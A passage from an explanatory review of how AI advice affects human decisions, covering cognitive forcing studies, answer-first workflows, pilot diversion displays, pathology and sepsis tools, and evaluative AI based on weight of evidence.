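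The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. Only the second of these makes sure the pilot has an answer before seeing the machine's, though the pilot may enter one carelessly. The other two just give the pilot a chance to think.

### Cognitive forcing with lay people

Before AI, physicians used cognitive forcing in the form of checklists, diagnostic time-outs and explicitly ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing another. Some participants saw the AI's proposal and explanation immediately, some used one of the three forcing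 designs, and some had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But people who received wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

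The overall figure hides a loss. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by one. The rest must have disappeared on the meals where the AI was right, where the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but it shows how the trade works:

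change in accuracy = (1 − a) × G − a × L

Here a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, G is the accuracy gained from forcing when the AI is wrong, and L is the accuracy lost from forcing when the AI is right. If G is 19 points and L is 5, forcing lowers overall accuracy when a is above about 79%.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

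The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing mostly helped those who scored high. When the AI was wrong, high scorers chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Low scorers did so 6% and 3% of the time, not a significant difference. However, the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 points), so it is uncertain whether high scorers benefited more. Only high scorers trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice.

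Forcing does not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about violence risk in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition.

### What experts do with advice that comes second

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the order of judgement affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

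The radiologists reported 71% of flagged findings when they saw the AI's output first and 65% when they answered first. To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers compared findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off. The AI was almost equally confident about both, so a jump in the radiologists' answers at that point probably came from the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points with the AI first and 11 points with the radiologist first. Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care, where mistakes were most dangerous. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings with the AI first and 65% when they answered first, compared with 76% and 65% of other flagged findings.

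Radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Answering first did not slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, possibly because those who had already answered often gave the AI's output only a brief look.

Fogliato and colleagues also separated cases by whether the AI was right, using the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. When the AI was right, radiologists who answered first were 94% accurate and those who saw the AI first were 96% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. The AI was right on about 94% of all findings, so by the formula, answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. With so few participants, these differences may be due to chance, but they show how a small loss on correct advice can outweigh a larger gain on wrong advice.

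Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran a larger experiment and controlled the quality of the AI advice by planting an error in half of the recommendations. The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to answer before seeing the advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The group that saw the advice first could also review its answers, so a second look alone cannot explain the results.

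When advice was misleading, answering first multiplied the odds of a fully correct answer by 1.91. When advice was correct, it multiplied them by 0.82, which was not a significant change. Yan warns that this doesn't prove answering first does no harm, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13. If 70% of answers would be correct when people see correct advice first, the estimate implies 66% when they answer first, with an interval of 58% to 72%. The benefit of answering first easily outweighs a loss of that size in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but probably not with a system that is wrong one time in twenty.

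### Why people discount correct advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "incorrect self-reliance" for keeping a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice. One explanation is that people who have stated a view become committed to it and look for reasons to keep it. Another is that reconsidering a finished judgement takes extra work, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest is like returning to a task after an interruption. Neither they nor Yan measured these causes directly. The distinction matters for design because a system that showed only the disagreements would reduce the work but not the commitment. Asking for a rough leaning instead of a formal answer might weaken the commitment, though none of these experiments tried it.

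Forcing is meant to reduce overreliance, which may be the less common problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than overreliance, although this varied greatly with context. A design that makes people more independent can make under-reliance worse.

There may still be reasons other than accuracy to let the professional go first. In an experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read accounts of medical consultations. Their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. Participants saw this order as a safeguard against wrong AI advice. How the physician had used AI had less effect on their willingness to follow the physician's advice.

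### Physicians and language models

The 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, published in final form in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared AI-first and physician-first diagnosis using a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Seventy physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven could see the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional reference sources, then gave their answers to the model. The model returned its own analysis, with a table of agreements and disagreements and a short critique of each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. The AI-first group could also consult such a table.

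The AI-first group's three-point lead in overall score was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of physician first to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, and this difference was statistically significant. It also averaged slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

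The physicians who answered first were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. The table of disagreements may have helped by showing them where to look again. The model was also much better than the physicians at these cases, whereas the radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI. But the comparison is loose, because each of the physicians' cases combined several answers, while each X-ray finding was a single yes or no.

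Two features of the trial make its results harder to interpret. The groups did not receive equally independent advice, because the model tended to echo a physician's first answer when given one. The 75% score for physicians without AI also comes from the first answers of the physician-first group, who knew they would get AI help. If this made them less careful, as may have happened in the kidney trial, the benefit of both workflows is smaller than it looks.

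### Forcing questions about an AI-written plan

Many newer AI systems write a plan and then carry it out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing questions help people judge such plans. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. In every group, the AI went first. Participants read its plan and draft, rated how ready the work was, answered forcing questions, and then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

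One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance, which here meant accepting flawed work, was lowest in the group that questioned assumptions and highest in the group that considered what-if questions. The two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This suggests that questioning assumptions works better than asking what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that it works better than asking nothing.

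Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to tracing the consequences of a hypothetical change taking more effort than spotting an assumption. The wording may also have mattered. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions separately for each step and supplied possible answers, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The assumption questions were therefore more specific and may have directed people towards the error.

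The ranking of the two kinds of question is tentative because a regression in the paper's appendix reverses the order in the main results. The regression adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. Flawed plans are also easier to judge than sound ones in the regression, again the opposite of the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones in the regression, but they describe the outcome as accuracy.

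Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with doing neither.

### The work before the first answer

Answering first is useful only if people can form a reasonable answer in the time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

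With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and also remembered more of the documents. The extra time greatly improved their work but did little for the others. The chatbot could help with any part of the task, so the experiment did not directly test when to show a recommendation. But it suggests that making people start alone is a poor choice when they are short of time, like a pilot with a heart attack patient on board.

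Cognitive forcing changes when the AI's answer appears but doesn't help people reach their own. A pilot who must name an airport first still has to pull the scattered data together alone, which is the step pilots find hard. Similarly, the people who replaced ingredients without AI picked the right ingredient to remove less than half the time and found the task harder than those with AI did.

Cognitive forcing is therefore only partly process-oriented support. It leaves room for forward reasoning but does not assist it. Le and colleagues favour Miller's evaluative AI because it avoids the choice between having the person or the AI decide first, and helps people while they are still weighing the possibilities. The marked-up table of airports does the same for the pilot, and the AI can still make a recommendation at the end.

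## Showing information and warnings instead of a verdict

One kind of process-oriented support finds facts, filters them or marks the ones that matter. Engineers call a screen that does this a status display. A command display instead shows the operator what to do. If ice forms on an aircraft, for example, a status display might show that it is on the tail, while a command display might show an instruction to retract the flaps.

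In a 2001 paper, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status displays with command displays. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The researchers varied how accurate the aid was and how familiar the type of icing was. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The loss was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar icing. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

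A likely reason is that a pilot given a false status report still has to decide what to do about it. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling before acting, whereas a command tells the pilot what to do without that step. But a pilot who believes a false report can reason correctly from it and still do the wrong thing, so status displays reduce the harm from errors without eliminating it.

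### An experiment with airline pilots

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a more elaborate system in their diversion experiment. The participants were 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers. They had a median of 2,500 flight hours but had carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions. Each sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator with one of four versions of the system on a tablet, and eight pilots used each version.

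| Version | During normal flight | After an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Airports sorted by flying time, with no marks |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Airports sorted by score, up to three of them recommended, with problems in yellow or red |
| Continuous support | Airports with general problems in yellow or red | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | As with continuous support | As with recommendations |

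Pilots already keep track of where they could land, even when nothing is wrong. With continuous support, the marks help them keep this plan up to date.

The recommendations came from a scoring function that the researchers had tuned by hand:

score of an airport = Σ (weight of each criterion × subscore for that criterion)

The subscores penalised missing a criterion more heavily than they rewarded comfortably exceeding it. The researchers knew exactly what the system left out, but there were so many criteria that a pilot could not easily tell why one airport scored higher than another. A learned model might make errors that are harder to foresee.

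Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the researchers expected pilots to accept, and 30 of the 32 did. The second was the heart attack on the flight from Tenerife, for which the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected disagreement because four pilots in an earlier focus group had wanted to fly to Faro or turn back, but 31 pilots chose Casablanca. With so little disagreement in either case, these two emergencies provide almost no evidence about overreliance.

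In the third emergency, pilots on a flight from Sharm El Sheikh learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed their destination, Hamburg. The system recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, but did not account for traffic. Every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers had told pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. If a pilot asked about traffic, they replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity. The pilots who still chose Hanover were those who had not considered traffic.

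| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Chose Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations produced significantly more of these errors than the plain table, with an increase from one pilot to six. If the two versions were equivalent, chance would produce an increase at least that large about 2% of the time (p = 0.02, one-sided Fisher's exact test). The figures are 14% for continuous support and 28% for both together. The 2% result is weaker than it looks because the researchers made three such comparisons, and the strictest common correction would raise it to 6%.

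These results do not show that hints are safer than recommendations. Comparing six errors with four gives a p-value of about 0.30, and comparing six with three gives about 0.16. If the true error rates were 75% and 50%, researchers would need nearly 60 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment supports the claim that recommendations misled pilots in this emergency, but it does not establish how much better the alternatives are.

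Only one pilot made an error with the plain table, but the seven who avoided Hanover did not all do so because of traffic. Five thought of traffic, the same number as in the group with both kinds of support, and two preferred Berlin because it was closer. The difference is larger in the last column, where seven pilots chose Berlin with the plain table and none did with recommendations alone. Berlin was an acceptable choice, but the system did not recommend it because its weather was slightly worse.

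### How a harmless warning misled pilots

Part of the shift away from Berlin seems to have come from the coloured marks. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking conditions of "medium to good", and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table either didn't mention the wet runway or briefly noted that it was no problem. Many pilots with the AI versions also judged the runway safe but found the red hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one pilot in the continuous support group, who had looked at Hanover for that reason.

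The mark showed the fact correctly but misrepresented its importance. A designer who decides how wet a runway must be before it turns red sets an evidence threshold, which pilots may adopt in place of their own. The marks also drew attention to what the system could measure. The screen had no red mark for traffic, so a pilot who treated the absence of red as reassurance would have been falsely reassured about traffic at Hanover.

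In the group with recommendations alone, three pilots initially set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves. Only two pilots in the group considered traffic, and both were among these three. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that forward reasoning helped pilots think beyond the system's limits. That is plausible, but the pilots chose whether to ignore the recommendations, and more careful pilots may have been more likely both to ignore them and to consider traffic.

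### Decision times and interruptions

Pilots with hints did not take longer than pilots with recommendations, although the researchers had expected them to. After the engine failure, pilots with the plain table were slowest. Compared with them, pilots decided on average 85 seconds sooner with recommendations, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support and 119 seconds sooner with both. The last two differences were significant at the 5% level, but the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

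In the medical emergency, pilots with both recommendations and continuous support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. This is the main evidence that adding continuous support to recommendations saves time, but it is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.073, which the researchers count as significant at a looser 10% level. The plain table was about as fast as either kind of support alone, because pilots in a hurry checked only the nearest airport or two. In the Hamburg emergency, where nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ between the versions.

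Pilots' comments as they worked help to explain the 82 seconds. Many of those with continuous support had already settled on Casablanca during normal flight, in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support then used the recommendation to confirm an airport they had in mind. Only two of the eight with recommendations alone did so, and most of the rest first had to check whether Casablanca was suitable, which took longer.

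Timing started only when the pilot opened the emergency screen, so these times leave out the minutes spent studying the table beforehand. That is a sensible way to measure speed in an emergency, and pilots prepare for diversions anyway. But in a job where people do not already prepare, continuous support would add work even when nothing goes wrong.

Also, the preparation clearly helped in only one of the three emergencies. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess the airports. In the Hamburg emergency, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination.

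### What the pilots valued

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of relevant information. Even the plain table provided this. At some airlines, pilots already fill in a similar table by hand. But six pilots found the full table overwhelming, and several suggested that the AI show less, for instance by hiding very bad airports or mentioning the weather only where it was noteworthy.

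Every pilot accepted the coloured marks in principle, although seven stressed that the marks had to make sense. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or saw no use in them. One pilot compared the problem to a captain working with a first officer. If the captain names a favourite airport first, the first officer will probably agree, so it is better for the captain to hear the first officer's view before revealing a preference. Asking for the pilot's own answer before showing a recommendation follows the same rule.

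Relatively few pilots asked how the AI worked. Seventeen wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot who misreads such a figure can make a serious mistake even when every number is correct, and explaining the scoring function would not prevent it.

Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some did this to challenge them, relaxing a criterion they thought unimportant to see whether the system would then rank their own favourite first. One pilot could not get his choice ranked first however he adjusted the criteria, and this made him reconsider it.

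### Guiding pathologists to suspicious tissue

Unlike an airport table, which fits on one screen, a scanned tissue sample can be so large that most of the work is finding anything in it. After surgery for colon cancer, pathologists search the patient's lymph nodes for tumour cells, which may mean that the cancer has spread. Linköping University (2022) reports that pathologists find the task fairly easy but slow and tedious.

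*Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) describes a tool for this task. It shows the pathologist several suspicious regions but, as Zhang and colleagues note, not whether the model classifies them as tumour or how confident it is. The pathologist judges each region by eye and, if none contains a tumour, treats the whole sample as free of cancer. Six pathologists tested the tool and worked faster with it, with no loss of quality.

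The tool gives no verdict on the regions it shows, but it effectively gives one on all the tissue it does not show. Its designers therefore set the model's threshold to miss as few tumours as possible, and accepted that the pathologist would have to dismiss more harmless regions. Suppose a pathologist always judges the displayed regions correctly. Then

share of cleared samples that contain a tumour = π × (1 − s) ÷ [π × (1 − s) + (1 − π)]

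where π is the share of all samples that contain a tumour and s is the chance that the tool displays tumour tissue when there is some. If a fifth of samples contain a tumour and s is 95%, about one cleared sample in 80 has a tumour that nobody has seen. If s is 99%, it is one in 400.

Pathologists can leave the suggestions at any time and examine all the tissue as usual. Linköping University describes this freedom as a safety barrier, and says that most users at first look at the suggestions but ignore them, then use them more as their confidence grows. But the barrier works only while pathologists keep looking at unmarked tissue. Models like this one can fail when a laboratory switches to another manufacturer's dye, and a pathologist who has stopped checking the rest of the sample would have little chance of noticing the failure.

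Two other studies found that pathologists with this kind of help outperformed both unaided pathologists and the AI alone. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, six pathologists reviewed 70 slides with and without outlines around likely tumour tissue. They detected 91% of micrometastases, which are very small secondary tumours, with the outlines and 83% without them. In *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023), 15 medical professionals used an AI tool to navigate large tumour images. They saw more than twice as many relevant patterns in the same time as with manual navigation. On average, they also missed fewer patterns, and a larger share of those they reported were real, compared with manual navigation or the AI alone.

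Radiologists given probability estimates and physicians given language models gained less than they could have. Pathologists may do better because software can scan every part of a sample without tiring, and a pathologist can then quickly judge each small region it marks. That check is likely to reveal an error, at least when the error is a false mark. But neither pathology study gave a comparison group a plain verdict on each slide, so the benefit may come as much from the task as from the form of support.

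### Making a verdict easier to correct

Some medical questions require a single number, which marked regions do not supply. In *Verification Staircase*, Lindvall and Molin (2020) discuss a cancer drug whose use depends on the share of tumour cells with a stained membrane. The drug is unlikely to work if the share is below 1% and likely to work if it is above 50%. A model can report "3%", but a pathologist who doubts this has to count the cells by hand, a problem they call a "verification cliff". They argue that unless the model comes with very strong guarantees, pathologists will always reject its answer and do the full count.

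Their alternative lets the pathologist check part of the model's work. It shows small sample patches of the tissue, grouped by whether the model classified them as stained. The pathologist drags any misplaced patch into the right group, and the program immediately updates the percentage and its margin of error. If the whole range within that margin lies well away from a cut-off, the pathologist can stop.

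Checking enough patches became too much work when the share of stained cells was close to a cut-off. If each patch contributes one independent classification, the margin of error for a share p based on n patches is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When 20% of the cells are stained, 50 patches give a range of roughly 9% to 31%, which lies between the two cut-offs. When 1.5% are stained, the pathologist needs about 2,300 patches for the range to lie entirely above 1%. Lindvall and Molin noticed that the model tended to make the same mistake on similar-looking cells, so they grouped those cells and let the pathologist correct a whole group at once.

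Three pathologists tried the resulting tool. At first they wanted to inspect individual cells, and they said they would need time alone with the tool to learn what mistakes it made. They thought they could probably learn when a quick check was enough, but the test was too small and short to show whether they would.

### Suggesting the next test

Physicians who suspect sepsis often lack the information they need. A blood culture takes at least eight hours, and a patient can die before then. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital records system included a commercial AI tool, the Epic sepsis module. All six had come to ignore the module, which calculates a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

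One reason was that the alerts came late. The model needed data that did not exist when a patient first arrived, and an emergency physician estimated that relying on it would put her three to four hours behind. Sometimes an alert appeared after she had already begun treatment, and staff still had to respond to it. Most alerts were also false. The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 87%, which probably means almost seven false alerts for every true one. The same physician said that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour. The module included a breakdown of what drove each score, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it.

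Better predictions and clearer explanations might fix those faults, but the clinicians also complained that a score did not help them decide what to do next, such as which tests to order. The researchers therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that ranks up to five missing tests by how much each would reduce the uncertainty in its prediction of sepsis over the next four hours.

To do this, the program fills in each missing result with many plausible values and makes a prediction for each set. The spread of these predictions, U, measures its uncertainty. It then imagines that one test has come back with a particular result, and calculates the spread again. It repeats this for 500 possible results of the test and takes the average:

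expected reduction from test i = U − (1/500) × Σ Uᵢₖ

where Uᵢₖ is the spread that remains if test i gives its kth imagined result. Suppose the predictions for a patient have a spread of 12 percentage points. If a lactate test would reduce this to 7 on average, and a white blood cell count would reduce it to 10, the lactate test comes first. Clinicians can also click on a test to see how the forecast might change before they draw any blood.

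The researchers tested the method on stored hospital records. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. The AUC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected. The selected tests thus gave nearly all the benefit of the full set. But the researchers did not compare them with an equal number of tests chosen by physicians, so the result does not show that the program chooses better than physicians do.

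A test that narrows the prediction is not always worth doing. If a physician would treat any patient whose risk is above 30%, narrowing the estimate from "60% to 90%" to "70% to 80%" does not change the decision. The most useful test is the one most likely to change the treatment, and ranking tests only by how much they reduce uncertainty can fail to put that test first.

The same six clinicians liked the prototype and said they would use its suggestions. They felt less in competition with it because the diagnosis remained theirs. Their approval is weak evidence, since the researchers had built SepsisLab to address these clinicians' complaints and did not measure whether it improved their diagnoses. SepsisLab also still shows a risk score like the old module's, so the clinicians were not judging test suggestions alone. One physician, told which tests the model needed, responded, "you got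 it, buddy, I will order those labs". People can follow a suggested test as uncritically as a suggested diagnosis. Advice about a step still has the advantage that an unnecessary blood test usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, but keeping the physician's judgement engaged would be a greater advantage.

Language models could extend this kind of help beyond a fixed list of tests. *AInsight* (Abolnejadian, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient. Every 20 seconds it identifies the patient's problem and the treatments under discussion, retrieves the five most relevant documents from a collection of Canadian health data, and displays a short summary with its sources. The researchers have tested it only by reading sample conversations aloud, so it is unknown how doctors would use it or whether it would distract them.

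### Which information changes experts' reasoning

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, examined how individual pieces of information from AI affect physicians treating sepsis. They first observed six intensive care teams on morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult cases, three with different AI displays and one without AI. The displays combined eight kinds of information, which the researchers call reasoning cues, including unusual features of the case, risk scores, how often other clinicians had chosen a given treatment, and a recommended plan. Most of the cues came from the records of similar patients.

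Even a neutral list of options may steer people towards what is on it. One patient needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid in his body. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered starting them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The groups were small, and a one-sided Fisher's test of the difference gives p of about 0.06. The study did not measure whether the physicians' decisions were right, so the extra diuretics could have helped or harmed.

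A warning could also lead physicians to do the opposite of what it seemed to imply. For another patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but her most recent heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. Unlike the red runway, which pushed pilots away from Berlin, this flag made physicians look more closely. This may be because the flag stated a fact they could compare with the rest of the record, whereas the red colour conveyed a judgement without a reason.

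Other cues had smaller effects. A middling risk score encouraged some physicians to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response before committing themselves. Learning that few clinicians had chosen a plan made some physicians reconsider it, which is useful only if the other clinicians were right. Information about how the patient resembled others had no visible influence. This suggests that when screen space is limited, designers should prioritize what is unusual about a case over what is typical.

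The physicians mostly wanted help where practice varies, such as deciding how much fluid to give. They saw little use for it in decisions that guidelines already settle, such as starting antibiotics promptly. Some wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression. One wanted something to interrupt habitual thinking and make the team pause, like the attention signals that researchers have tested in chess.

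Choosing when to interrupt is difficult. Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases for their complexity, yet many of the physicians considered them routine and saw little need for support. A physician who mistakes a case for routine could benefit most from a warning about an unusual feature, but is also least likely to look for one.

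## Giving the evidence for and against each possible answer

Status displays and highlights draw a person's attention to facts, but the person still has to work out which answer each fact favours, and how strongly. Evaluative AI helps with that step. The person picks a possible answer, or hypothesis, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The person can then pick another hypothesis, and the system need not recommend any of them. A pilot who selects Faro might see good weather listed for it and ten extra minutes of flying listed against it, and could then select Casablanca to compare.

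### The argument for evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed the idea by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person has in mind and then offers points for and against. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk said they would prefer Bluster. An AI that explains its recommendations is like Bluster, and cognitive forcing is like having Bluster pause before giving an opinion.

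The argument for Prudence starts from how people explain things that puzzle them. They notice something unexpected, think of possible causes, look for evidence for or against each one, and settle on the cause that fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts do much the same, using intuition to narrow the options to a few and then examining these one at a time. If a machine gives a recommendation, a doctor who is trying to explain a patient's symptoms must also work out why the machine's output was "melanoma". Conventional explanations help only with that second task, and Miller wants the machine to help with the first.

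The most relevant evidence in the paper comes from a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people the evidence against their favourite answer, but a weaker reason to withhold a recommendation, because people could test the machine's suggestion in the same way if the machine supplied the evidence against it. The case for withholding it depends on people testing a machine's hypothesis less thoroughly than their own. The study can't show whether they do, because the trainees were testing their own ideas.

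Miller also warns designers not to suppress intuition, citing a study in which intuition led to better diagnoses in gastroenterology than working through hypotheses step by step. That finding raises doubts about a tool built around testing hypotheses. But doctors may use step-by-step reasoning mainly for cases they do not recognise, which would make the method look worse than it is.

The paper includes a mock-up of a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Highlighting three diagnoses avoids anchoring the doctor on one, but it is also in effect a verdict on the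 other four, just as the pathology tool in effect gives a verdict on the tissue it doesn't display.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. AI that recommends an answer may be better when stakes are low, time is short or there are very many decisions to make. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more effort and be less popular. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that adopts the framework, makes the same point about effort.

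### Weight of evidence

A list of points for and against is more useful if it also indicates how strong each point is. Le and colleagues used a measure called weight of evidence, which builds on work by the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and a feature x of the case, it is

woe(h|x) = log [P(x|h) ÷ P(x|not h)]

where P(x|h) is the probability of seeing the feature if h is true, and P(x|not h) is the probability of seeing it if h is false. A positive weight supports h, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero is neutral. The total for a case is the sum over its features:

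woe(h) = Σ woe(h|xᵢ)

This total plus the logarithm of the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the evidence) equals the logarithm of the odds afterwards.

Suppose that equal numbers of houses have low, medium and high prices, so the prior odds that a house has a high price are 1 to 2. This house's construction quality is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, and its age is 0.6 times as common. The weights of evidence are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.10 and −0.51. They add up to 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a high price has therefore risen from 33% to 47%, but the house is still slightly more likely not to have one. High may nevertheless be the best single guess, since low and medium share the other 53%.

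A screen that shows only the evidence leaves out the prior odds. If h were a disease that affects one patient in 100, the same two pieces of evidence would raise its probability to just under 2%, but the bars on the screen would look the same. The user has to remember how rare the disease is and adjust for that.

Adding up the weights also assumes that the features are independent, both when h is true and when it is false. But real features overlap, and a builder who spends more on construction probably spends more on the kitchen too. If construction and kitchen quality each had a ratio of 3 but conveyed the same information, the correct odds of a high price would be 1.5, or 60%. Adding both weights would give odds of 4.5, or 82%. The radiologists who treated an AI's estimate as independent of their own reading made the same kind of mistake.

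With three or more hypotheses, adding the weights of evidence can give wrong probabilities even if the features are independent within each price band. Suppose 90% of low-priced houses, 50% of medium-priced houses and 10% of high-priced houses are old, and the same percentages have poor kitchens. Knowing that a house is old doesn't change the probability that it is medium-priced, because half of the medium-priced houses are old and so are half of all the others. The same is true of a poor kitchen. Both weights for "medium" are therefore zero, so adding them leaves its probability at its starting value of 33%, but the correct figure for an old house with a poor kitchen is 23%. This method gives probabilities of 82% for low, 33% for medium and 1% for high, which add up to 116%.

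In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation instead. This approach represents claims as a network in which some claims support or attack others. Such a network could in principle record that two points overlap or one undermines another. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a system.

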